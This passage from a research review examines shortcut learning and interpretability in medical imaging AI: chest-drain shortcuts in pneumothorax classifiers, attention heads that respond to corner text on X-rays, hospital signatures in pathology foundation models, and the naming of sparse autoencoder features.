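If somebody already knows about the drain, simpler repairs are available. In September 2026, Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, proposed one that leaves the network untouched and corrects its scores. They reason that a well-trained classifier learns how common the disease is among patients with a drain and among patients without one, and adjusts its scores accordingly. The repair undoes that adjustment. The correction is easiest to write in odds, the chance of disease divided by the chance of no disease. With prevalence $\pi_g$ in group $g$ and the same target prevalence $\pi^*$ for everyone, the corrected score $r'$ follows from the original score $r$:

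$$\frac{r'}{1-r'}=\frac{r}{1-r}\cdot\frac{\pi^*/(1-\pi^*)}{\pi_g/(1-\pi_g)}$$

Suppose 75% of patients with a drain have a pneumothorax, 25% of those without one do, and the target prevalence is 50%. The correction lowers a score of 0.6 to 0.33 for a patient with a drain and raises a score of 0.4 to 0.67 for a patient without one, which reverses their ranking. For the same purpose, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve to each group on validation data instead of applying the formula directly.

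They trained a DenseNet on CheXpert images in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the others did not. To check whether it relied on the drain, they tested it on patients with untreated pneumothoraces and healthy patients with drains. The AUROC was 0.23, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because the network usually gave the healthy patient with the drain the higher score. After the correction, the AUROC was 0.73. This test set also has only 25 patients per group, but the change of 0.50 is far larger than the sampling error of about 0.07.

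The correction changed only the final scores, so the signs of a collapsed lung must already have been available to the network but outweighed by the drain. In two frozen foundation models, the correction raised the AUROC on the same hard comparison from 0.57 to 0.87 (MedSigLIP) and from 0.64 to 0.89 (MedImageInsight). On the easy comparison, where the pneumothorax patients have the drains, it lowered the AUROC from about 0.9 to 0.76 and 0.73, respectively. Both models then did better on the hard comparison than on the easy one, so the correction probably went too far.

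These figures can't be compared directly with those of Fel and colleagues, who used a different measure and a training set with no counterexamples. Prevalence calibration would fail on such a set, because it can't calibrate on a group in which everyone or no one has the disease. But Fel and colleagues also needed counterexamples, in their pool and their validation set. The main practical drawback of calibration is that the software needs each new patient's drain status. Kina and Petersen labelled most of their images with a drain detector whose AUROC was only 0.84, and they discarded the images on which it was unsure, which a hospital can't do with its patients.

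In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026) avoided that requirement by using drain labels only in training. A clinician told an AI coding agent that drains might be a shortcut. The agent trained a drain detector, used it to label the NIH images, and balanced the training data across the four combinations. It also added adversarial training, in which a second network tries to detect the drain from the classifier's activations and the classifier learns to prevent it. This method changes the activations without requiring anyone to interpret them.

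The correlation between the classifier's output and the presence of a drain, controlling for the disease, fell from 0.53 to 0.07. For patients without drains, the AUROC rose on every test set, for example from 0.70 to 0.90 at a hospital in Nagoya. At the recommended threshold, the new classifier detected 68% of pneumothoraces in patients without a drain and 55% in patients with one, so it now does better on the patients who need it. The test sets come from several hospitals, so these results are stronger evidence that the repair works than either of the 100-patient tests.

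Both of these methods work only for a shortcut that someone has already identified. Rueckel and colleagues tried showing the network where the disease is, which might also work against unknown shortcuts. For their final prototype, people outlined the pneumothorax on every positive training image, and the network learned to find the outline as well as give a diagnosis. Its AUROC in Munich was 0.892 for patients with a drain and 0.831 for those without, a gap of 0.06, compared with 0.17 for the intermediate prototype. Some of the improvement may come from the training images, more than half of which were from hospitals that had not contributed to the earlier version. The outlines also took a lot of work, since expert radiologists had to check them on almost 4,000 X-rays.

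## An attention head that responds to text on X-rays

None of the repairs to the drain shortcut required knowing which part of the network detected the drain. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi try to find the part responsible for a different shortcut. They report that a single attention head responds to the text that hospitals stamp in the corner of chest X-rays, and that they detected no change in the classifier's output when they switched it off. They conclude that auditors have to look inside the model as well as test its outputs. The evidence that the head responds to something in the corner is fairly good, but there is no evidence yet that any diagnosis depends on the head.

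### Searching 144 heads

The researchers used ViT-Base/16, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which cuts each image into 196 patches. An extra item called the CLS token gathers information from the patches, and the output layer bases its prediction on that token. For each head, they recorded how much weight each patch received when the head passed information to the CLS token. They summarised how concentrated the weights $a_i$ were by their entropy:

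$$H=-\sum_i a_i\ln a_i$$

An attention head's entropy is 0 if it puts all its weight on one image patch and 5.28 if it spreads the weight equally over all 196. In the first six layers, entropy averaged 5.0 to 5.2. Only three heads fell below 3.0. One of them, head 10 in layer 8, put 34.6% of its weight on a single patch, compared with 12.4% for the next most concentrated head. On the first X-ray the researchers examined, that patch contained the stamp "D CLINO". The figure for that X-ray is also 34.6%, so the ranking of heads may be based on one image.

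They then ran 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection through the network. For each one, they divided the head's average attention weight on the nine patches at the top left by its average on the 36 central patches, which they used to represent the lungs. They called an image spurious if this corner-to-lung ratio was above 2, and 123 images met that threshold. The ratio averaged 57.5 in those images and 0.77 in the others.

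The ratios are this large mainly because the centre gets so little weight. In affected images, each corner patch received an average weight of 0.0164, about three times what it would get under an even spread. The nine corner patches together received about 15% of the head's weight. The paper also reports a significant difference in ratios between the two groups (p < 0.0001), but this was bound to happen because the researchers had used the same ratio to form the groups.

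It is also uncertain whether the head responds to text in particular. The paper doesn't report how many X-rays had text in the corner. Text would normally increase both contrast and edge density there, but affected images had only higher contrast, without a significantly higher density of edges (p = 0.622). The paper sometimes calls the head a "corner-contrast detector", which is the safer description.

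### Erasing the corner

The researchers edited the X-rays to test whether the contents of the corner caused the head to attend to it. Covering the corner with a grey square raised the attention weight on the lungs, but it also raised the weight on the corner because the square stood out. They then switched to inpainting, which fills a region to match its surroundings, and the weight on the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. The weight on the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in affected images and hardly changed in the others (a factor of 0.99).

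This is decent evidence that something visible in the corner draws the head's attention weight. But the researchers measured only where the weight went, not whether the diagnosis changed. A head's weights always add up to 1, so any weight that leaves the corner has to go elsewhere.

The same search found similar heads in two other transformers, and the original head behaved similarly on X-rays from the NIH collection.

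| Network and images | Head | Affected images | Average ratio, affected | Average ratio, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, COVID-19 | Layer 8, head 10 | 62% | 57.5 | 0.77 |
| ViT-Base, NIH | Layer 8, head 10 | 79% | 34.9 | 0.92 |
| DeiT-Base, COVID-19 | Layer 9, head 2 | 88% | 11.8 | 1.11 |
| ViT-Large, COVID-19 | Layer 8, head 8 | 80% | 16.2 | 0.53 |

The ViT-Base network in this search was trained only on everyday photographs, so it can't have learned that a stamp predicts a disease. At most, a diagnostic model built on the network might later exploit this head.

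Muhumuza and Kalenzi therefore checked whether the behaviour survives training on X-rays. They first retrained only the last two layers, and 122 of the 123 affected images remained affected. This result was almost certain, because layer 8 comes before the retrained layers and so did not change. They then retrained all twelve layers on 200 images, and 121 of the 123 remained affected. The total number of affected images rose from 123 to 125, which they interpret as a sign that training may entrench the shortcut. Two images are far too few to support that, and the average ratio over all 200 images fell from 35.6 to 29.2. Even if no diagnosis depended on the head, it would persist, because changing it would not reduce the training loss.

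### Switching the head off

The researchers ran the ablation on classifiers that other people had trained on X-rays. The main one was *vit-chest-xray*, which a single contributor, codewithdark, shared publicly on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It chooses among four findings and "no finding". The table shows how often its prediction changed, along with the result for a second classifier that detects pneumonia.

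| Classifier and ablation | All images | Affected | Others | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes, one head off | 5.0% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Five classes, three heads off | 10.0% | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |
| Pneumonia, one head off | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |

If the classifier relied on corner text through this head, switching it off should have changed more predictions in affected images. It didn't, but the numbers are tiny. The first row amounts to 6 of 123 affected images and 4 of 77 others. The standard error of the difference is

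$$\sqrt{\frac{0.049\times0.951}{123}+\frac{0.052\times0.948}{77}}\approx0.032$$

so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 points in one direction to 6 in the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 5% to 10%, the researchers would have needed about 430 images in each group.

Counting changed predictions is also a coarse measure. With a threshold of 0.5, a pneumonia score can fall from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the prediction. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, recommends a continuous score for this reason. Huang also found that a natural way of coding the ablation zeroes part of the layer's output after the network has mixed the heads together, so it doesn't switch off a single head. In the language model GPT-2 small, this faulty version and a correct one produced lists of the five most important heads with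 no head in common. Muhumuza and Kalenzi say they zeroed the heads, but not whether they did so before or after this mixing.

The paper doesn't report whether head 10 in layer 8 responds to corners in these two classifiers. Its position doesn't guarantee that it does, since the corresponding head in DeiT-Base, a network with the same layout, is in another layer. The test images also came from a different collection than the classifiers' training data. A classifier that had learned to associate one hospital's stamp with pneumonia might not respond to other hospitals' stamps.

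Removing three heads doesn't help much either. The researchers chose the two extra heads because their weights were concentrated, and report no evidence that either one attends more to the corner.

### Redundant or unused

Muhumuza and Kalenzi attribute the null results to redundancy. They argue that other parts of the network also carry the information about the text, so removing a few heads doesn't change the output. The alternative explanation is that the head responds to the text but the diagnosis doesn't depend on it.

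Suppose three heads each detect a stamp, and a later layer raises the pneumonia score by 0.2 if any of them does. Switching off one or two heads doesn't change the score, but erasing the stamp lowers it by 0.2. If the later layer doesn't use these heads, erasing the stamp doesn't change the score either.

The triple ablation doubled the number of changed predictions without affecting stamped images more, and the researchers argue that this rules out a weak signal. But switching off any three working heads would probably change some predictions, so the result fits both explanations equally well.

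Redundancy does occur in similar models. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Replacing the activation of any single head in the image encoder restored at most 5% of the correct answer's lead, but replacing whole layers showed that the encoder mattered. However, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that a handful of heads accounted for nearly all of the effect on its tasks. Researchers therefore have to demonstrate redundancy in each case.

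Several experiments could distinguish the two explanations for the corner head.

| Experiment | If other parts back up the head | If the diagnosis doesn't depend on the text |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the text and run the classifier | The score changes more than when researchers erase a blank area of the same size | The score changes no more than that |
| Replace a whole layer's activations with those from the erased copy | The score moves towards that of the erased copy | The score shows no consistent change |
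| Replace the stamp with another hospital's | The score depends on the stamp | The score stays about the same |

Testing the classifier at a hospital with different stamps would help too, although its accuracy could drop there for many other reasons. Pasting that hospital's stamps onto the original X-rays isolates the effect of the text.

Researchers can also trace the head's contribution to the output. A transformer's final embedding is a sum of contributions from its parts, so they can calculate each head's share of a score separately. In *Debiasing CLIP*, Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025) used this to find heads that pushed a classifier towards the wrong bird because of the background. Editing those heads raised worst-group accuracy from 49.7% to 73.3% in the smallest model, while the same edits to random heads worked poorly. For the corner head, a large direct contribution in stamped images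 would be strong evidence against the rival explanation. A small one would be less conclusive, since a head in layer 8 can also affect the output through the four layers after it.

The paper calls the circuit "completely invisible to output-level evaluation", but erasing the text and checking whether the diagnosis changes is an output-level evaluation. The researchers already had 200 inpainted X-rays and two classifiers to run them on. The text is a shortcut only if some change to it alters the diagnosis, which an ordinary test can detect. Until someone runs the erasure test, I think the rival explanation is the better default, because it doesn't require undiscovered backup heads.

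### Weight on a patch and influence on the answer

A patch can receive a lot of attention weight but have little influence on the model's answer, because later layers may not use the head's output. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Attention Without Grounding*, measured both in chest X-ray models. They covered each of 256 patches in turn and recorded how far the model's preference for its answer fell. In three versions of MedGemma, the correlation between a patch's attention weight and this effect was between −0.05 and −0.17 on one dataset and about +0.06 on another, so attention was almost useless as a guide to influence. Covering one patch at a time can miss information that several patches share, but a corner stamp is small enough for the method to work reasonably well.

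A network may give a patch heavy attention weight without using what the patch shows. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found that large vision transformers reuse about 2% of patches, mostly in uniform background, to store information about the whole image. A classifier given one of these patches identified aircraft types with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 17.1% for an ordinary patch. When the researchers retrained the networks with a few extra blank tokens, called registers, the storage patches disappeared.

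Later work complicates this account. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) found such patches in some smaller networks too, as well as patches that attract heavy attention without the unusually large activations that mark storage. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the large activations to a small set of units and, without retraining, moved those activations to an extra token outside the image.

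The corner head doesn't fit this pattern well, although a dark, empty corner of an X-ray would be a natural place to store information. Storage patches resemble their neighbours, whereas corners in the affected images had high contrast. When inpainting made the corner more like its surroundings, the head's weight on it usually fell. Whether medical image classifiers store information this way is underexplored, according to *Beyond Classification* (2026). Researchers could test the corner head by moving any stored information to a token outside the X-ray and seeing whether the head's weight moves with it.

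### What a circuit claim has to show

Researchers need to establish necessity, sufficiency and specificity to show that a circuit carries a shortcut. They have not established necessity for the corner head, which would require showing that switching it off removes the stamp's influence on the diagnosis.

Sufficiency means that the circuit can produce the effect without help from the rest of the network. Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, test this in vision transformers by keeping the circuit's normal activations and replacing all others with those from a copy of the image in which the object has been painted out. They call the circuit faithful if

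$$\mathcal{M}(E)-\mathcal{M}(E_C)\le\epsilon$$

where $\mathcal{M}(E)$ is the accuracy of the full network, $\mathcal{M}(E_C)$ the accuracy with only the circuit intact, and $\epsilon$ a small tolerance. *Characterize Then Distill* (2026), a study of clinical notes, copies the heads' activations into another patient's note and checks whether the model's decision follows. The equivalent for X-rays would be to copy the corner head's activation from a stamped image into an unstamped one and see whether the diagnosis changes.

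A head's effect is specific if it is larger than that of comparable heads and doesn't come from general damage to the model. *Characterize Then Distill* explains why this matters: "A ranking of 1,600 heads always has a top". Its own procedure labelled 309 heads as helpful and 282 as harmful at points in the notes where the model had nothing to decide. Huang's experiment shows how hard specificity is to establish. Switching off five selected heads in GPT-2 hurt a word-copying task far more than switching off random heads did, on examples not used to select them. But the difference was not clearly specific to copying (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274).

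Two studies of medical models come closer to this standard than the corner head does. *CRAFT* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looked for heads that let a misleading sentence in the prompt override a correct reading of the image. It selected heads whose removal reduced this error but did little harm on ordinary questions. Removing these heads, fewer than 1% of the total, cut the rate at which models followed the misleading text by up to 41 percentage points, which is good evidence that the heads are necessary for the error. To argue that they are also sufficient, the paper uses probes and tracks the model's leading answer from layer to layer, but neither method can show that the heads are enough by themselves. The study also put the misleading text in the prompt, not in the image.

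In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied how text inside images affects models based on CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. Like Muhumuza and Kalenzi, they began by finding heads that put a lot of weight on text. They then switched these heads off one after another, keeping a head off only if accuracy on images with misleading text improved, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary images fell by a full percentage point. In a skin-lesion model, adding misleading text lowered accuracy on a melanoma dataset from 84.1% to 62.1%. With the selected heads off, accuracy was 81.4% with the misleading text and 84.4% without it.

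This shows that the selected heads are necessary for the text's effect in a medical image model, and that removing them does little other harm. The paper doesn't compare these heads with random ones or test whether they are sufficient. The added text also named a wrong diagnosis, unlike a hospital stamp. In a general-purpose model the same size as ViT-Base, the method switched off 8 of 144 heads, so removing one or three might not be enough if a diagnostic model did rely on stamps.

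Hufe and colleagues also tried a defence that requires no knowledge of the heads, which was to find and blur text in images with ordinary software. On everyday photographs with misleading text, blurring gave higher accuracy than switching off heads in all five model sizes. In the size that the skin-lesion model is based on, accuracy was 75.1% with blurring and 72.2% with heads switched off. Blurring has to run on every new image, while switching off heads is a one-time change. For a hospital worried about stamps on X-rays, that is a minor drawback in a method that doesn't depend on finding the right heads.

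## Readable features inside pathology and radiology foundation models

Software can find and blur a hospital's stamp on an X-ray because the stamp occupies one small part of the image. A hospital's pathology laboratory cuts, dyes and scans tissue to make its slide images, and each step affects colour and texture across the whole image, so there is no single area to crop or for a heat map to highlight. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) might do better if some of the features they find represent the laboratory rather than the disease.

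### How a slide becomes a score

A scanned slide is too large for a network to process at once, so the software cuts it into tiles. *SCALE* (Qin, Liu-Swetz and colleagues, 2026) used 141.1 million tiles from 10,484 slides, about 13,500 per slide. Each tile was 256 pixels wide and covered tissue about an eighth of a millimetre across.

A pathology foundation model converts each tile $i$ into an embedding $x_i$, here a list of 1,536 numbers. A small second network then has to give one answer for the whole slide, because the training labels usually describe the patient's cancer and not the individual tiles. It typically does this by attention pooling. The small network gives each tile an importance $u_i$, converts these values into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average:

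$$a_i=\frac{e^{u_i}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}},\qquad h=\sum_i a_ix_i$$

An output layer turns $h$ into a score. A slide heat map colours each tile by its weight $a_i$, so brighter tiles count for more in the average. The colour doesn't show whether a tile raised or lowered the score. With output weights $w$, tile $i$ adds $a_i(w\cdot x_i)$ to the sum used to compute the score. Suppose a slide has three tiles with attention weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and $w\cdot x_i$ is 5, −5 and 1. Their contributions are 2, −2 and 0.2. The two bright tiles cancel out, so only the faintest tile moves the score towards cancer.

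The map also doesn't show what the network responded to inside a tile. Qin and colleagues give the example of a model that classifies a slide of colon tissue as normal. Normal tissue across the slide supports that answer, so the map may highlight the entire slide.

The attention weights still carry some information. In all nine tasks the researchers tried, editing the tiles with the most attention to resemble a different diagnosis moved the score at least as far as editing randomly chosen tiles.

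### Slides that identify their hospital

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) examined The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection of more than 20,000 slide images from many hospitals. Researchers had trained networks on it to predict survival, mutations and much else, often without testing them on any other collection.

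Howard and colleagues trained a convolutional network to recognise which hospital had submitted a slide. Its average AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the type of cancer. A network given only the patients' clinical characteristics averaged 0.623, so differences between the patients explain little of this performance. Laboratories often use software to adjust slides to a standard colour, but the average AUROC was still above 0.85 after every such adjustment.

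To test whether this affected medical predictions, Howard and colleagues compared two ways of splitting the data. In ordinary cross-validation, researchers divide the patients into three groups, train on two and test on the third, and slides from the same hospital end up in all three. Howard and colleagues also made splits that kept each hospital's slides in one group, so every test used hospitals absent from the training data. The table gives the AUROC for some of the worst results.

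| Prediction | Hospitals mixed | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Genetic ancestry, squamous lung cancer | 0.789 | 0.504 |
| *ALK* gene fusion, squamous lung cancer | 0.678 | 0.404 |
| *RHOA* mutation, head and neck cancer | 0.733 | 0.470 |
| *RNF43* mutation, colorectal cancer | 0.688 | 0.494 |

The average drop across 58 characteristics was 0.069. The networks could predict 56 of them when hospitals were mixed, but could no longer detect 20 of those when hospitals were kept apart. Scores hardly changed for characteristics with a clear visible basis, such as the grade of a kidney tumour or the type of breast cancer. Some of the mutations are rare, so chance may account for part of their drop. A real link between tissue and mutation would also go undetected if it existed at only one hospital.

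Splitting the same data differently revealed this fault, and looking inside the network helped explain its cause. Howard and colleagues plotted the hospital classifier's activations for breast cancer and saw the slides arranged from mostly blue-purple dye to mostly pink, which suggested that staining was important. They then took slides from a single hospital and added an artificial staining fault to 23 of 69 patients. A network identified those patients perfectly, and its AUROC fell no lower than 0.934 after colour adjustment, showing that a staining difference can survive the usual correction.

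Training a network to classify cancers may make it more sensitive to which hospital a slide came from. *Biased data, biased AI* compared two networks of the same design on slides from more than 140 institutions. Features from the network trained on everyday objects identified the institution with 70% accuracy, while features from the one trained to classify TCGA cancers did so with more than 86%.

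### Hospital signatures in foundation models

Developers hoped that foundation models, which train on far larger and more varied collections, would ignore such differences. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of them on 2,000 patches of tissue from five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 patches with the most similar embeddings and calculated a robustness index:

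$$R=\frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

with both counts added up over all patches. If a typical patch has 30 neighbours with its cancer type and 40 from its centre, the index is 0.75. That is roughly the result for Phikon-v2, which scored 0.74. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. A neighbour that matches on both counts adds one to each total, which pulls the index towards 1 and makes models look more alike than they are.

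A simple classifier on Phikon-v2's embeddings identified which centre a patch came from with 99.3% accuracy and the cancer type with 83.0%. As with race in chest X-rays, this proves only that the embeddings contain the information. De Jong and colleagues also used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each patch the most common label among the most similar training patches. Its errors are easy to trace, because anyone can look up which neighbours had the wrong label. If the centre had no influence, 20% of those neighbours would come from the patch's own centre. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

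This shows that the signature can cause errors, but the classifier was very simple and the task was artificial, since hospitals don't need software to tell breast tissue from colon tissue.

In *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (2025), Kömen, de Jong and colleagues extended the work to 20 models, 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, and found deficits in every model. *Nature Communications* published the study in June 2026. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, linear probes identified the hospital with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier called a clearly malignant patch normal because it had learned to associate the patch's hospital with healthy tissue.

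Models trained on more data tended to be more robust. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.692 between training-set size and robustness in Kömen and colleagues' results. It also reports that adjusting the slide colours and correcting the embeddings together did not remove the drop in performance between centres.

Developers have responded to these measurements. Kömen and colleagues released their tests as a public benchmark, PathoROB, and BIFOLD reports that developers of new models now publish PathoROB scores alongside accuracy. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (July 2026) describes retraining ten models to make them more robust and evaluating them with PathoROB. Some caution is warranted because the company Aignostics helped create the benchmark and promotes its own model, Atlas 2, partly on its PathoROB results. Still, counting neighbours and training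 probes examine a model's internal representation, and here they gave developers a fault to work on. Both methods need a record of which hospital each slide came from, but not named features.

### SAE features in pathology

An SAE could in principle go further by separating the laboratory's signature from the biology. Le and colleagues (2024) at PathAI, a pathology software company, trained one on a pathology foundation model in *Learning biologically relevant features in a pathology foundation model using sparse autoencoders*. Individual features correlated strongly with the number of plasma cells or lymphocytes, two kinds of immune cell, in the image. The researchers did not find such features in a model trained on everyday photographs. A correlation with cell counts is better evidence than a convincing name, because other people can test it and find it wrong. Le and colleagues also report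 that the model became robust to scanner type in its later layers.

Other pathology models evidently do not become fully robust. In *EXPOSE*, Witte, Lennartz and colleagues (2026) studied H0-mini, a compact pathology model, using 8,141 prostate samples, each imaged in two scanning setups. Because both images show the same tissue, any consistent difference must come from the setup. They trained an SAE with 3,840 features, then a linear classifier that used those features to tell the two setups apart. They ranked the features by their weight in the classifier. Setting the top features to zero should remove the effect of the setup and leave the biological information. They then trained another classifier on images from one setup to predict whether the cancer would return within five years. They tested it on both setups and on four sets of slides that the laboratory had prepared or scanned differently.

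| Input to the relapse classifier | AUROC, familiar setups | AUROC, unfamiliar setups |
|---|---|---|
| Original embedding, no SAE | 0.684 | 0.614 |
| All 3,840 SAE features | 0.693 | 0.609 |
| 256 features removed | 0.696 | 0.610 |
| 3,500 features removed | 0.692 | 0.622 |

The best result on unfamiliar setups is 0.008 higher than a plain classifier's on the original embedding, but it required removing 91% of the features, which is hard to describe as isolating the scanner. A developer with data from only the two familiar setups would have removed 256 features, the number that works best on those setups, and would have scored slightly below the plain classifier on unfamiliar ones. On one of the four unfamiliar sets, the plain classifier beat every version with an SAE.

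Witte and colleagues displayed the samples that most strongly activated the scanner-related features, and these pictures may be the method's most useful result for an auditor. The features mostly responded to ordinary tissue structures, often the same ones in both setups, and only some also responded to the background. Someone working from the pictures alone would probably have given the features biological names. The linear classifier found the connection with the scanner because it had the scanner labels.

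### Editing a slide to change the diagnosis

Qin and colleagues use SAE features to make counterfactual slides, which addresses what an attention map leaves out. Their method has five steps:

1. They train an SAE with 12,288 features on the TCGA tiles and collect typical tiles for each feature.
2. For a chosen target, such as "tumour", they select a feature that is strongly associated with slides of that class.
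3. They take the tiles with the most attention and shift their embeddings towards the feature's typical pattern.
4. An image generator draws new tissue to match each shifted embedding, working in overlapping windows so that the edges blend.
5. They run the original model on the new image to see whether its answer changes.

Here, the explained model's own attention determines where the edits go, whereas the COVID-19 work with CycleGAN made its edits without using the classifier.

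The researchers tested nine changes of diagnosis on 134 slides. In colon tissue, editing about 6% of the tiles brought the probability of a tumour close to 1. For one change between two aggressive growth patterns in prostate cancer, editing about 1% raised the probability of the new pattern above 0.9. In head and neck cancers, the model's prediction changed from no human papillomavirus (HPV) to HPV only after the researchers edited half the tiles, and editing all of them raised the probability of HPV only to about 0.7.

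Six pathologists judged 30 cases, two per case, without knowing how each image had been made. In 58 of the 60 assessments, they thought the edited image fitted the target diagnosis better than the original did. In 55, they rated the edited image as more plausible than the images from both simpler methods. One method changed a single SAE feature at a time, which often produced artefacts or unintended changes. The other generated each window separately, which left visible seams.

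Most SAE studies lack clinicians' judgements like these, but the comparisons were limited. An image can look more plausible than one with seams and still look odd beside real tissue. In the second comparison, the original slide was easy to beat because it belonged to a different class.

The pathologists were also not asked about laboratory differences such as staining. Howard and colleagues found that HPV status in head and neck cancer differs significantly between the hospitals in TCGA. If the typical tiles for an HPV-related feature come mainly from a few hospitals, shifting an embedding towards them could transfer those hospitals' staining along with the biology. The model's output would change and the tissue would look right, but nobody could tell whether the model had responded to the staining or the biology. Researchers could check by running a hospital classifier on the slides before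 and after editing, or by editing only the colour.

Qin and colleagues suggest that pathologists could use such images to discover when a model relies on staining or background texture. They did not test this on a model with a known fault.

### Writing X-ray reports from named features

Radiology reports are a convenient source of feature names because most X-rays come with one. Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues built SAE-Rad, which writes reports from SAE features, in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features* (2024). They trained an SAE with 49,152 features on RAD-DINO's embeddings, with an average of 13.6 active per image. To name each feature, they gave the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet the reports of the ten X-rays that activated the feature most and asked what the reports had in common. For a new X-ray, Claude writes the report from the names of the active features.

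An automatic scorer checked the reports for 14 common findings, using F1, which combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of true findings that the report includes. SAE-Rad scored 34.3 out of 100. CheXagent, a model trained on over a million X-rays, scored 22.5, and copying the report of the most similar X-ray scored 25.5. MAIRA-2, the best report-writing model at the time, scored 41.6.

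One radiologist, who did not know which system had written what, also corrected 30 reports on ten X-rays. The table counts the sentences.

| System | Sentences | Edited or deleted | Errors with significant clinical impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-Rad | 59 | 45 | 3 |
| CheXagent | 62 | 52 | 8 |
| Copy of the nearest report | 44 | 35 | 5 |

The difference between three errors and eight is encouraging, but it is only about one and a half standard errors, even if every sentence is treated as an independent test. About three quarters of SAE-Rad's sentences needed changes, but most of those changes made no clinical difference.

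The radiologist judged the finished reports and never saw the features. Abdulaal and colleagues call their system "verifiably faithful" to the image model. That would help oversight because a doctor could trace a wrong sentence to the feature behind it, but only if the features are named correctly. The SAE also captured only 84.3% of the variation in RAD-DINO's embeddings, so the reports can't mention anything encoded only in the rest.

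### Steering a report-writing model

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) studied MAIRA-2 itself, which combines an image encoder with a language model of 7 billion weights. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on the middle layer of the language model. GPT-4o named the features from text alone, because the researchers doubted that it could read X-rays reliably. A language model then used each name to predict which new examples would activate the feature.

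Only 288 features, or 1.8%, had an F1 above 0.75 on this test, and 46% scored below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. Even 0.75 is a modest standard, because half of the examples normally activated the feature, so a judge that always answered "yes" would score 0.67. The best names included "chest tube placement or removal" (0.96), which an auditor worried about chest drains would want to see. A name describing use of the word "however" also scored highly (0.93).

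The researchers then tried steering, which adds a feature's direction to the model's activations to make the concept stronger in the report. A hospital might use steering to stop a model from mentioning findings it often gets wrong, or from inventing statements, such as a claim that someone telephoned the doctor. A language model compared the reports from before and after steering for 7,906 studies and judged whether the intended content had changed and whether anything else had.

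Steering the most successful feature changed the intended content and nothing else in 11.3% of reports. Averaged over all the features tested, about 35% of reports did not change. The feature for telephone notifications was among the worst. Steering it altered other content in more than half of the reports and almost never affected the notifications. In one example, the original report stated that there was no pneumothorax and the steered report described a small one.

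Some of these failures may be due to the judge or the test. For example, if a report already describes fluid around both lungs, strengthening the fluid feature should change nothing. Bouzid and colleagues also point to possible faults in the SAE and in their steering method, which adds the same amount at every word. Whatever the cause, nobody could use a control like this on patients' reports. The researchers also note that on general language models, nearly all steering methods did much worse than rewriting the prompt or retraining.

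### Ten features for CT and MRI

Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained SAEs on embeddings of 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. The embeddings came from BiomedParse, a biomedical model, and DINOv3, a general-purpose one. With BiomedParse, a classifier that used only ten SAE features reached 87.8% of the AUROC of a classifier that used the whole embedding.

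The percentage sounds better than it is. The full embedding had an AUROC of 0.907, so ten features reached about 0.80. But guessing has an AUROC of 0.5 and would "recover" 55% on the same scale. Measured from guessing upwards, the ten features kept

$$\frac{0.796-0.5}{0.907-0.5}\approx0.73$$

or 73% of the performance. That is still a lot for ten numbers in place of 1,536. The tasks were anatomical, however, and the collection excluded diseased cases, so the result says nothing about whether ten features would be enough to find a tumour.

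MedGemma, which also named the features in MedSAE, named the 100 most consistent features for each model and, in a separate run, had to pick the right name for each feature from five options. No clinician took part in either step. MedGemma picked correctly for 83 of the DINOv3 features and 70 of the BiomedParse features, while guessing would get about 20 right for each model.

### Whether the names can be trusted

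Much of this work relies on one language model checking another, or itself.

| Study | Source of the names or meaning | Who or what checked, and what they judged |
|---|---|---|
| Le and colleagues | Cell counts | Statistical correlation |
| Qin and colleagues | Typical tissue tiles | Six pathologists judged edited images |
| Abdulaal and colleagues | Claude, from written reports | One radiologist judged finished reports |
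| Bouzid and colleagues | GPT-4o, from text | A language model judged names and steering |
| Renzulli and colleagues (MedSAE) | MedGemma, from X-rays | MedGemma judged names |
| Wesp and colleagues | MedGemma, from images and scan details | MedGemma judged names |

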